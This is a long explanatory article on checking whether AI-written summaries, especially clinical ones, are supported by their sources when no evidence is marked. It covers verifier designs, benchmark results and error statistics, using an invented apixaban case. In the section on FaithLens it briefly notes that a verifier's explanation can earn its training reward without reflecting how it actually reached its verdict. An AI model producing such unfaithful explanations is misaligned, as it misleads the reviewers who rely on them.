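# Checking that AI-written summaries are supported by their sources when no one has marked the evidence

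## What it means for a summary to be grounded, and which reference material can be missing

A summary is grounded when its source document supports every statement in it. The idea comes from research on automatic summarisation, where language models write fluent text that can include names, figures and events that aren't in the source. Grounding matters most when people act on a summary without going back to the source, such as a doctor who takes over a patient's care based on a discharge summary, or a lawyer who relies on a digest of a judgment.

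People can check such summaries by hand, but it is slow. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had three clinicians compare each of 13,290 statements, drawn from hospital summaries for 100 patients, with the patients' notes. This took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement. Few hospitals could spare that much clinician time for every discharge, so researchers have built programs that make the comparison automatically.

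The source is the document or set of documents that the summary should condense. A claim is one checkable statement from the summary, and a single sentence often contains several. A verifier is a model or program that takes a claim and a source text and returns a verdict or score on whether the text supports the claim.

### The test for support

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give the standard definition of support in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a statement s, read as of a particular time, "attributable to identified sources" if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the set of source passages. In other words, a careful reader who has only the source would accept that it states or implies the claim.

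The test only works on a claim that makes sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" fails before anyone checks the evidence, because a reader can't tell who was 25, or when. One first has to write out the full meaning ("George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released") and then test that version. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source while annotators judged whether a text was intelligible, because readers who can see the source tend to fill in the missing details of a vague sentence without noticing.

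Support also allows inference, which makes its limits less clear. A passage that gives Harrison's birth date and the album's release date supports the claim about his age, although the reader has to subtract. The running times of three films support a claim about the total length of "The Lord of the Rings" trilogy only for a reader who knows that those three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to reject a summary that changes even a slight detail or drops important context. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) set a similar standard in *VeriTrail*. They require the source to strongly imply the entire claim, without assumptions or outside knowledge, and use a separate "inconclusive" verdict for sources that are ambiguous or contradict themselves.

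Trained people apply this test fairly consistently. In Rashkin and colleagues' paper, pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time on whether a news summary was supported. Two of the paper's authors then rated 50 of the summaries as experts. Most of their disagreements with the annotators came from vague wording, which the experts judged more harshly. Human judgements of support therefore vary somewhat, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a verifier's performance.

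### An invented example

The patient and the three notes below are invented.

- Note 1, Monday 10:00, emergency department: "74-year-old woman, palpitations since yesterday. ECG shows atrial fibrillation. Past history: hypertension."
- Note 2, Monday 18:00, ward doctor: "Heart rate settled. Stroke risk discussed with patient. Start apixaban 5 mg twice daily."
- Note 3, Wednesday 07:00, night nurse: "Comfortable overnight. No bleeding or bruising seen this shift."

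Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to clots and strokes. Apixaban reduces blood clotting, and its main risk is bleeding. A language model summarizes the notes in one sentence: "Started apixaban 5 mg twice daily for new atrial fibrillation; no bleeding."

That sentence contains at least five claims, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

- The patient started apixaban, at a dose of 5 mg twice daily. These are two claims, and one line of note 2 covers both. The dose is a matter of matching a figure and a frequency exactly; "5 mg once daily" would differ by a single word and be wrong. A very strict reader might add that note 2 is an order, and that no note records anyone giving the first tablet.
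- The atrial fibrillation was new. This is a claim about the time before Monday. The word "new" appears in none of the notes, so the reader has to infer it from symptoms that began the day before and a past history that lists only hypertension. One cardiology letter from two years earlier would overturn the inference, which means that the relevant evidence is the whole earlier record.
- The atrial fibrillation was the reason for the apixaban. Note 1 has the diagnosis and note 2 has the drug, but nothing connects them except the mention of stroke risk. Doctors also prescribe apixaban for clots in the leg. To make the link, the reader must combine two notes and know some medicine.
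- The patient had no bleeding. Note 3 covers one night. The claim covers the whole period on the drug, and for Monday night and all of Tuesday the notes are silent. (Whether silence can ever count as support is a hard problem of its own.)

On a strict reading, the source supports the dose but does not fully support the absence of bleeding. Whether it supports the newness and the reason depends on how much inference the reader is allowed to make. A single verdict on the whole sentence would hide these differences. Chung and colleagues' clinicians had the same trouble with real summaries. On text written by a language model, they agreed 88.5% of the time about single claims and 84.7% about full sentences.

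Splitting a summary into separate claims can create errors or miss them. In one of Chung and colleagues' cases, a summary listed several tests and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. The program that split it produced the nonsensical claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge each news summary as a whole, because two statements that are each supported can mislead when put together, for instance in the wrong order.

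### Grounded, true, complete, useful

Support is a relation between two texts. *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains* (Agarwal, 2024) requires a text to be faithful to its source regardless of the facts in the outside world, and most work on verifiers does the same. If the woman in the example told the ward doctor about a penicillin allergy and nobody wrote it down, a summary that mentions the allergy is true but ungrounded. If the doctor meant to order 2.5 mg but typed 5 mg, a summary that repeats the typed dose is grounded but wrong, and even a perfect verifier will pass it. Chung and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system, which treats the patient's record as true and complete. Real records contain misdiagnoses and outdated text copied forward, and an old error can remain in the file after a later note has corrected it.

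Researchers have disagreed about whether true additions are a fault. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call them "factual hallucinations" and accept them where they improve the summary, as when a sports report draws on knowledge of the game. Their own counts give this position little support, since over 90% of the material their models added from outside the article was false. Those models are long obsolete, and current ones are probably right more often. But an added fact is harder to check in a discharge summary than in a news summary, because the reader usually has only the record to check it against.

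More recent test results also suggest that grounding and knowledge are separate abilities. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on two sets of tasks, one answered from a supplied document and the other from memory. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% with documents and 30.6% from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% with documents and 57.1% from memory. The sets differ in difficulty, so percentages can't be compared between them, but the ranking of the two models reverses from one set to the other.

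Lawyers may use "grounded" differently. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of legal research tools, counts an answer as grounded only if it rests on case law that governs the question. The study calls an answer "misgrounded" if it faithfully reports a case from the wrong jurisdiction, even though that answer is grounded in the computer-science sense. A verifier that has only the supplied documents can test only for the computer-science sense.

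A grounded summary can still be incomplete or unhelpful. "A 74-year-old woman had palpitations" is a fully grounded summary of the three notes, but it leaves out the anticoagulant. A check that starts from the claims in a summary cannot detect omissions, and Chung and colleagues say that their system does not address them. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), an earlier version of the document-based test, disqualified answers that were fully grounded but did not meaningfully address the user's request. Without such a rule, a model could score well by writing very little.

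### Four things that "no gold standard" can mean

The phrase "no gold standard" covers four different gaps, and each puts different methods out of reach.

There may be no reference summary, meaning a human-written summary to compare with the machine's. Without one, evaluators can't use ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences two summaries share, or similar measures of overlap. The loss is small for judging support. Maynez and colleagues found that ROUGE scores had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.20 with human judgements of faithfulness, compared with 0.43 for a method that checks the summary directly against the source. Reference summaries are also often ungrounded. In Maynez and colleagues' sample of BBC articles, 76.9% of the journalists' own one-sentence summaries contained something the article did not support, and Rashkin and colleagues found only 54% of the intelligible reference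 summaries in a set from CNN and the Daily Mail to be supported by their sources. The journalists knew things that were not in the article and had no instructions to leave them out. The lack of a reference does remove a guard against trivial summaries, since, as Maynez and colleagues point out, the first sentence of any document passes a check that tests only for support.

Gold evidence, the passages that experts have marked as supporting or refuting a given claim, can also be missing. In the example, it would be an annotation linking the dose to the last line of note 2. Without gold evidence, nobody can train a program on examples of correctly chosen passages or measure what share of the right passages a search step found. The verifier has to read the whole source or search it unaided. If it then rejects a true claim about the dose, nobody can tell from the verdict alone whether it misread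 note 2 or never retrieved it.

Gold labels, which are human verdicts on whether each claim is supported, can also be missing. A verifier can run without them, but no one can measure its errors directly or tune its threshold to the kind of document being checked. For example, a hospital that uses a verifier developed on news articles and labels none of its own summaries can't tell how often the verifier's scores are wrong.

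Finally, there may be no source at all, as when someone asks a model a question from memory. Support is then undefined, because the "according to" test has nothing to refer to. One can still check whether the answer is true, for example by searching the web, but that is a different task. In medicine, sources are often partly missing. Chung and colleagues note that when a patient is new to a hospital and nobody has imported their old records, much of an accurate summary will have no counterpart in the file.

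Most clinical and legal summaries fall between these extremes. The record or judgment exists, but nobody has marked the passages that bear on each claim or, often, labelled the claims themselves. The central question is how far one can trust a verifier without those marks and labels.

### Verifiers and how to count their errors

The two most common kinds of verifier are entailment models and LLM judges. An entailment model is a classifier trained to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Developers usually merge the last two categories into a single "not supported" verdict when checking summaries, as Agarwal does. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model given the claim, some source text and an instruction to return a verdict.

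Where human labels exist, two rates describe a verifier's errors. The catch rate is the share of unsupported claims that it flags, and the false-flag rate is the share of supported claims that it flags. The invented counts below cover 200 claims, 20 of which human readers found unsupported.

| | Humans: unsupported | Humans: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier flags the claim | 14 | 9 | 23 |
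| Verifier passes the claim | 6 | 171 | 177 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The catch rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and the false-flag rate is 9 out of 180, or 5%. The verifier and the humans agree on 185 of the 200 claims, or 92.5%. That is only slightly higher than the agreement for a verifier that passed everything, which would catch nothing and still agree with the humans on 180 claims, or 90%.

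Chance-corrected agreement is meant to expose this. The best-known version, Cohen's kappa, is (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected if both sides gave their verdicts at random, each in its usual proportions. In the table, the humans call 10% of claims unsupported and the verifier flags 11.5%. By chance, they would both say "unsupported" 1.15% of the time (0.10 × 0.115) and both say "supported" 79.65% of the time (0.90 × 0.885), so Pe is 0.808. Kappa is then 0.117 / 0.192, or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the verifier that passes everything.

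*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, explains that "chance" has more than one definition. The choice matters a great deal when unsupported claims are rare. Critics of Cohen's version have turned to an alternative by the statistician Kilem Gwet, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes its growing popularity. Gwet's coefficient is 0.91 for the table above and 0.89 for the verifier that passes everything.

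Chung and colleagues measured agreement among their clinicians with Gwet's coefficient. It was 0.88 over all the single claims in model-written summaries, but 0.09 over those that at least one clinician had marked "not supported". Selecting claims that already have a negative vote necessarily lowers agreement, so the second figure overstates the problem. Even so, most of the clinicians' disagreement was about claims other than those they accepted as supported, and a verifier is meant to catch those other claims.

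The share of claims that are unsupported also affects how likely a flag is to be correct. In the test sets that Agarwal assembled, that share ranges from 8% to 76%. With the catch rate and false-flag rate from the table, about 55% of flags would be correct at the low end and about 98% at the high end. A reviewer therefore needs an estimate of that share, as well as the two rates, to predict how many flags will be false alarms.

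Developers also use verifiers' scores to train models. Outcome supervision scores or rewards only a model's final output, such as the finished sentence about apixaban, while process supervision does this for each intermediate step, such as finding the dose in note 2.

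## How a verifier decides whether a source supports a claim

Most verifiers work in four steps. They split the summary into claims, search the source for passages relevant to each claim, score each claim-passage pair, and combine the scores into a verdict. Some designs skip a step. For example, a large language model can read a short source whole, without a search. The invented summary from the previous section ("Started apixaban 5 mg twice daily for new atrial fibrillation; no bleeding") shows what each step does and how it can fail.

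### The four steps on the apixaban summary

A language model usually splits the summary into claims and rewrites each one to make sense alone, so that "no bleeding" becomes "The patient had no bleeding after starting apixaban". If the split loses the word "new" and produces "The patient has atrial fibrillation", the verifier will confirm the claim from note 1 without checking whether the condition is new, which was the doubtful part. Losing a qualifier can also turn a supported claim into an unsupported one, as it would if the summary had said "no bleeding on Tuesday night" and the split kept only "no bleeding".

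The search step hardly matters for three short notes, but it matters a great deal for a record with hundreds of them. Search programs typically rank passages by their similarity to the claim, and they can miss relevant ones. If the search misses note 2, the verifier wrongly flags the dose, and a reviewer who opens the record will soon see the mistake. If the search misses a two-year-old cardiology letter that mentions atrial fibrillation, the verifier wrongly passes the word "new", and no flag prompts anyone to check the record. A poor search therefore causes the most unnoticed errors in claims that something is new or absent.

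For the scoring step, suppose the verifier is an entailment model. It takes one note and one claim and returns a probability that the note implies the claim. The scores below are invented.

| Claim | Note 1 | Note 2 | Note 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient started apixaban | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| The dose was 5 mg twice daily | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| The atrial fibrillation was new | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
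| The atrial fibrillation was the reason for the apixaban | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| The patient had no bleeding after starting apixaban | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The verifier flags a claim if its highest score from any single note is below 0.5. Here it flags only the claim about the reason for the drug. That claim needs notes 1 and 2 together, but the verifier scored each note separately. It passes the claim about bleeding because note 3 is worded so similarly, even though that note covers only one night.

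The last step combines the five results into one. The average of the highest scores is 0.74, which looks acceptable, and the share of claims above the cut-off is 80%. But the summary fails under a rule that every claim must pass. The same scores can therefore rate the summary as good, fairly good or bad, depending on how they are combined, and that choice doesn't involve reading the notes.

### Sentence-pair scoring

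The table follows a method that *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) introduced for news summaries. The method is now mainly of historical interest, but later systems adopted its two steps, which are to find each summary sentence's maximum score across the source passages and then average those maximums. In the paper's worked example, the three sentences of a summary have maximum scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67. Without the unsupported third sentence, it would score 0.985. When the same kind of model received the whole article and the whole summary at once, it missed the error, giving a probability of 0.91 that the article implied the summary.

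Laban and colleagues attributed this to the standard training collections for entailment models, which consist mostly of single sentences. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of supported items that the verifier passes. A verifier that passes everything scores 50%. A model trained on the standard MNLI collection scored 56.4% on whole texts and 70.3% on sentence pairs. A model also trained on VitaminC, a set of claims and evidence from Wikipedia revisions, scored 72.1% on both. Splitting the text thus compensated for a weakness in the model, and better training made splitting mostly unnecessary.

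When a verifier takes the maximum score, it is more likely to accept an unsupported claim if the source is long. Suppose an unsupported claim has a 1% chance of getting a high score by accident from any one passage. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 passages wrongly supports the claim is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Laban and colleagues noticed that their method was very sensitive to extreme scores, so their second version sorted all the scores for a summary sentence into 50 bins and learned a weight for each bin. This raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%.

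Neither version can handle a claim that combines information from two source sentences, a weakness Laban and colleagues acknowledge. Agarwal avoided it by training models that take up to 2,048 tokens (word pieces) in one pass. That is enough for a news article or the three invented notes, but far too little for the records of a long hospital stay.

### Small verifiers trained on made-up errors

Collecting real errors with human labels is slow, so developers began to create errors artificially. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) started from a claim written by a person. A language model split the claim into its smallest facts, and for each fact GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when read together. GPT-4 then wrote a document that contained all of these sentences and so supported the claim. To make an unsupported example, GPT-4 rewrote the document without one sentence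 of a pair, and a further check confirmed that the remaining material no longer implied the fact. A second procedure removed one sentence at a time from real news articles and recorded which facts each shortened text still supported.

Tang and colleagues trained a model of 770 million parameters on about 14,000 examples of this kind and 21,000 from an existing entailment collection. They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they built from ten sets of human-labelled claims, including news summaries, meeting summaries, Wikipedia sentences and answers from search engines. The model's balanced accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

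The paired sentences train a verifier to combine two pieces of evidence, which is what checking the reason for the apixaban requires. But both sentences sit in one short document, which averages 189 words in the first procedure. Tang and colleagues assume that a single document is enough to support each claim, and they acknowledge that their benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, does not require evidence from widely separated places or from several documents. Patient records do spread evidence this way, so a good score on LLM-AggreFact is only a weak sign that a verifier can combine note 1 and note 2.

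### Verifiers trained on a larger model's feedback

Developers can also have a large model label real summaries and train a small one on the results. *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset built this way, called FineSumFact. Ten language models wrote summaries of news, interviews, meetings, medical papers and other texts. Llama-3-70B then gave each summary sentence an error type and a reason, across 102,640 pairs of document and summary. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on this feedback reached 73.4% balanced accuracy against human labels, compared with 69.8% when trained on 5,853 human-labelled examples and 57.4% with no training for the task.

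Oh and colleagues conclude that a model's feedback can be more effective than human feedback, but their results mainly show the benefit of having more feedback. The small model scored 68.6% when trained on an eighth of the large model's feedback, slightly below the version trained on human labels, even though that eighth was more than twice the number of human examples. The human labels were also yes-or-no verdicts, without reasons or error types. The results are noisy, since training on half of the model's feedback gave a lower score than training on a quarter. The large model scored 77.3%, and a smaller model trained on its verdicts will tend to learn its mistakes.

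In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoid part of this problem by keeping the human labels when training FenCE, a verifier that gives claim-by-claim feedback. A larger model wrote a critique and a verdict for each labelled claim, and the team kept only the critiques whose verdict matched the human one. They also searched the web and other sources for more documents about each claim and filtered them in the same way. On LLM-AggreFact, the starting model scored 66.4%. Training on human labels alone raised this to 71.8%, adding critiques raised it to 73.7%, and adding the new documents raised it to 74.7%. Discarding every case where the larger model disagreed with the humans removes some bad labels, but it probably removes hard cases too. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that a similar filter can have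 this effect, and they added a selection step to keep the training examples varied.

Si and colleagues also trained their verifier to explain its verdicts, rewarding explanations that enabled a weaker model to reach the correct verdict. They report that the resulting 8-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 on 12 tasks. An explanation such as "note 3 covers one night only" would save a reviewer time. However, an explanation can earn the reward without describing how the verifier reached its own verdict.

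### LLM judges, and when splitting helps

The main design choice for an LLM judge is whether to have it assess a whole answer or split the answer first. FActScore, a method that Min and colleagues published in 2023, made splitting popular. It breaks a text into atomic facts, meaning statements too small to divide usefully, verifies each one against a knowledge source, and reports the percentage that are supported. Splitting greatly increases the number of checks. Tang and colleagues point out that the biographies in FActScore have only 110 to 150 words but contain 26 to 41 facts, so checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

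Tang and colleagues tested whether splitting claims into atomic facts improves accuracy. They split the claims in LLM-AggreFact, which typically contain two to four atomic facts each, and counted a claim as supported only if all of its facts were. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose by 0.3 points, while its cost roughly doubled. The accuracy of their own small model fell by 1.4 points, and changes for other verifiers ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. They recommend against splitting until it brings a clear benefit, except when the evidence must first be found, because a search for one small fact may succeed where a search for a long sentence fails.

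Zhang (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to label the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported in a single call. Zhang wrote four sets of instructions. Under the first, the judge had to split the candidate into claims and check each against the reference. Under the second, the holistic version, it had to assess the candidate as a whole, using a short list of criteria that included completeness. Under the third, it had to split the reference and check whether the candidate covered each part. The fourth combined both kinds of splitting.

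The test used 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two candidate answers per question. One candidate was an exact copy of the reference. In TruthfulQA, the other was a wrong answer, typically a popular misconception. ASQA has ambiguous questions with several correct answers, and QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists. In both, the other candidate contained only the first half of the correct answers and counted as partially supported. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, with the average number of tokens per call in brackets.

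| Design | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate | 97.5% (336) | 77.8% (570) | 97.5% (803) |
| Holistic | 97.0% (365) | 85.0% (493) | 99.3% (511) |
| Split the reference | 98.5% (327) | 97.5% (631) | 99.5% (862) |
| Split both | 98.0% (431) | 90.0% (852) | 98.3% (1,258) |

On ASQA, the holistic design beat candidate splitting by 7 to 16 points for all four judges that Zhang tested. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the half-answers as partial when it split the candidate, compared with 87% when it split the reference. Candidate splitting can miss omissions, like any check that starts from the claims. This isn't a flaw in a test of support, since every claim in a half-answer may be correct. Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers by hand, using a standard closer to factual correctness. Against those labels, candidate splitting beat the holistic design for all three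 judges compared, by one or two answers each.

TruthfulQA seems the better guide for support because its errors are false statements. On that dataset, candidate splitting scored at least as well as the holistic design for every judge, and significantly better, by about 3 points, for two of them. Another of Zhang's checks weakens this evidence. In a sample of 40 answers, Zhang replaced the reference with one from a different question. A judge that relied on the reference should then have stopped marking nearly every correct answer as "supported", but at most 5% of all verdicts changed. The judges apparently recognised many of the misconceptions from memory, which would not help them with an unfamiliar patient's notes.

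Splitting the summary therefore doesn't reliably affect accuracy, but it is useful in practice because it shows which part of a sentence failed and makes searching easier. A verifier meant to detect omissions should split the source instead, although this only works when everything in the source belongs in the summary, as is true of a reference answer but not of a patient record.

### Claim trees

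Some claims repeat the source and others require reasoning from it, so it may make sense to check them differently. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the NewSum workshop on summarisation, describes a system that does this. GPT-4o splits a summary into clause-length claims and sorts them into three types. Extractive claims can be directly confirmed or refuted by a passage, while inferential claims require several steps of reasoning. The third type, unverifiable claims, covers opinions and general background knowledge, which the system sets aside. The system organises all this as a tree, with the summary at the root, the claims as branches, and the evidence for each claim below it.

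Two small verifiers check each extractive claim, and the system rejects the claim only if both reject it. For an inferential claim, GPT-4o lists facts from the source, adds basic background knowledge where needed, and judges whether the claim follows from them. It then writes the argument as numbered premises and conclusions, checks each step, and corrects its first verdict if one fails.

In the apixaban summary, the dose would be an extractive claim and the reason for the drug an inferential one. The argument for that reason would use the diagnosis from note 1 and the prescription from note 2 as premises. It would also need the premise that doctors give apixaban to prevent strokes in atrial fibrillation. A reviewer could see that premise and reject it, but couldn't do so with only a score of 0.31. Note 3 matches the claim about bleeding so closely that GPT-4o might well sort the claim as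 extractive, and then no step would check how long a period the note covers. Oomen and colleagues say that such sorting errors carry through to the verdict.

On five of the sets in LLM-AggreFact, the tree averaged 74.6% balanced accuracy. GPT-4o alone scored 72.6%, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger successor to Tang and colleagues' model, scored 76.1%. The tree's score fell to 72.6% when every claim was sent down the inferential path and to 67.2% when every claim was sent down the extractive path. Oomen and colleagues take this as proof that sorting is necessary. However, one of the two small verifiers on the extractive path scored 73.5% alone on the unsplit claims. Splitting the claims, or requiring both verifiers to object, therefore seems to lower the score by several points, and sorting the claims mostly makes up for the loss. The tree did best on Wikipedia sentences, where 58% of the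 claims were inferential, but even there it led Bespoke-MiniCheck by only 0.7 points on 358 examples. Its advantage is that people can inspect the argument, but it requires many more model calls.

### How accurate verifiers were in late 2026

By November 2026, the top places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard were held by "decision models", a new kind of system that answers a closed question with a probability instead of generating text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the leading averages as 79.5% for nimble-v4-max, 79.0% for Clef, and 78.7% each for Decider v1.2 and Jev 1.13.0. The benchmark has gained an eleventh dataset since 2024. On the original ten, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4%, about three points above GPT-4's 2024 result. That is a small gain, given that language models improved greatly at most other tasks over the same period. Some of the benchmark's labels are ambiguous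 or wrong, which may hold scores down. On ExpertQA, for example, all of the leading systems score around 60%.

Hobbs and Hinson, who work for a company that sells checking software, tested their own product. It asks two commercial decision models questions about each claim, uses a general-purpose language model as well unless both are confident that the claim is supported, and counts a contradiction only if two of the models agree on it. It scored 79.5%, level with the best single model. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it passed 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than its strictest component did but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones, so combining the models mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other.

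The two decision models' separate error rates are more informative than their averages. Each model wrongly flagged about 11% of supported claims and missed about 33% of unsupported ones. If 10% of the claims in a summary were unsupported, only about 40% of such a verifier's flags would be correct. Results were also worse when systems checked several sentences at once against a full-length article, which is the format closest to a discharge summary. The six leading systems scored between 63.9% and 67.8% on that format. Hobbs and Hinson's product reached 76.5%, though this lead should be tested independently.

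### How errors add up over a long summary

Even if a verifier wrongly flags only a small share of supported claims, it can raise at least one false flag on most long summaries. Suppose a discharge summary has 40 claims, all supported, and the verifier wrongly flags 5% of supported claims. It will flag 2 of the 40 on average. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. At the 11% rate of the two decision models, the average is 4.4 false flags and the chance of at least one is about 99%.

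Errors are rarely independent. A verifier that misreads the abbreviation "AF", for example, may wrongly flag every claim that depends on it. Clustering leaves the expected number of false flags at 2 per summary but concentrates them in fewer summaries. In the extreme case where the verifier flags either all 40 claims in a summary or none, only 5% of summaries have any false flags.

Requiring every claim to pass is therefore unworkable for long summaries at present error rates. If errors are again assumed to be independent, the false-flag rate per claim would have to be under about 0.26% to keep the chance of any false flag on a fully supported 40-claim summary below 10%. Averaging the scores avoids false alarms but hides real errors. If 39 claims score 0.95 and an invented penicillin allergy scores 0.02, the mean is still 0.93. The alternative is to report flagged claims one by one, but a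 reviewer then has to clear several false flags per summary and gets no warning about errors the verifier missed.

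## Whether support can be judged when nobody has marked the evidence

It is tempting to blame a verifier's mistakes on the lack of gold evidence, but there is a fairly strong argument that a verifier doesn't need any:

1. Support is a relation between a claim and a text.
2. The verifier has the whole relevant text.
3. It can find the passages that matter.
4. It judges by those passages alone.

Conclusion: the verifier can judge support even if no expert has marked a single passage.

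The argument also assumes that the verifier reads the passages correctly, and the error rates in the previous section show that it often doesn't. But gold evidence only shows a verifier where to look, so it wouldn't prevent misreading. It might make a difference only to the four stated premises.

### Claims with no single right answer

Premise 1 is doubtful if careful readers of the same text reach different verdicts. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how often this happens in the test sets that developers use. They drew 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact, after discarding statements too vague to check. Four large language models gave each example a verdict with reasons, and at least one model disagreed with the human label on about 40% of the examples. LLM judges then rated the reasons for completeness, coherence and soundness.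 Only the 344 examples that passed all three went to human annotators.

Five of the paper's authors reviewed these, two per example, at about four minutes each. At first they agreed on only 52.4% of them, and they rechecked many of the disagreements for slips. They judged the original label wrong in 117 cases, the model wrong in 68, and 159 cases ambiguous. In the largest group of ambiguous cases, the document was incomplete or indirect, for example giving only part of a name that the claim gave in full. Others depended on a vague phrase, rounding, or knowledge a reader might lack, such as that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.

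Seo and colleagues put the 159 ambiguous examples in a set called GrayFacts and the rest, with corrected labels, in a set called ClearFacts. The table shows macro F1 scores for five of the nine verifiers they ranked. Macro F1 averages a verifier's performance on supported and unsupported claims and runs from 0 to 100.

| Verifier | Before cleaning (rank) | ClearFacts (rank) | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
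| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

MiniCheck-7B, the larger of the MiniCheck models, fell from second to fifth place once the doubtful labels were gone. The cleaning method probably explains some of this drop. An example reached the human reviewers only if a general language model's verdict differed from its label, so the cleaning could remove errors that lowered such models' scores but not errors that both they and the original annotators made. Seo and colleagues left the four screening models out of the ranking, but the remaining general models are likely to judge examples in similar ways. The same selection helps to explain the GrayFacts scores, which are far worse than chance. Still, o1 and Claude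 3.7 Sonnet agreed with each other on 85.3% of ClearFacts and only 69.2% of GrayFacts, so GrayFacts does seem harder to judge.

The best reply to this objection is that a convention can settle many doubtful cases. For example, the judge prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) tells the model to label a sentence unfaithful when in doubt. Metropolitansky and Larson's "inconclusive" verdict is another option. Worked examples can also convey a convention. When Seo and colleagues added nine examples to the prompt, nearly every model improved, and o1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7 on ClearFacts.

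Marking the evidence wouldn't remove the ambiguity. Even if an expert marked the sentence about the Red Devils, or the notes that bear on whether the atrial fibrillation was "new", readers would still disagree about how much inference to allow. Premise 1 therefore holds for most claims, as long as someone has set the standard and the verifier can decline to answer yes or no.

### Why "unsupported" is harder to establish than "supported"

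For a summary, premise 2 is close to true by definition, because the source is whatever the summary was supposed to condense. Patient records often lack documents they should contain, but that is a separate problem. Premise 3 is much less certain, and how much this matters depends on the verdict.

One passage can establish support. If a verifier points to "Start apixaban 5 mg twice daily" in note 2, a reviewer can confirm the dose in seconds, and the verifier has in effect marked the evidence itself. A verdict of "unsupported" means that no passage or combination of passages supports the claim. A record with 300 notes contains 44,850 pairs of notes and about 4.5 million sets of three, and any of them might together support a claim that no single note does. No verifier checks them all, so the verdict is an inference from a limited search that found nothing convincing.

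Failing to find evidence can be a weak sign that a claim is unsupported, even when the search is good. If 180 of 200 claims are supported and the verifier's only error is missing the evidence for 5% of those 180, it will flag 29 claims as unsupported, 9 of them wrongly. For more than 90% of the flags to be correct, the search could miss the evidence for only about 1% of the supported claims.

For "no bleeding", the asymmetry is reversed. A single note of a nosebleed on Tuesday would refute the claim, but supporting it takes notes that cover the whole period on the drug. The prompt in *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) has a good rule for this: a model may return a definite negative only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. Complete evidence for a different period, such as the single night in note 3, doesn't count.

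If no note mentions bleeding, the source neither supports nor contradicts the claim "no bleeding". *LLMpedia* (2026) has a fixed rule that its judge may answer "refuted" only when the evidence positively contradicts the claim. Without the rule, a judge tends to treat "the evidence does not mention X" as "the evidence refutes X". A verifier with only two labels will flag a claim whether the source contradicts it or doesn't mention it, but the reviewer should correct the claim in the first case and search further or narrow it in the second.

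A promising way to check a claim that something is absent is to split it into several questions about what is present. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether judges notice when an AI-written clinical note leaves something out. Rewording the prompt and taking votes didn't make the judges usable, but having them check a list of facts one at a time recovered much of the lost performance. A similar method should work for "no bleeding". The verifier would check, for Monday night, Tuesday and Tuesday night in turn, whether a note records that the patient was free of bleeding. It would find such a note only for Tuesday night, so the reviewer could see that the claim is unsupported for Monday night and Tuesday.

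### Judging whether the evidence is sufficient

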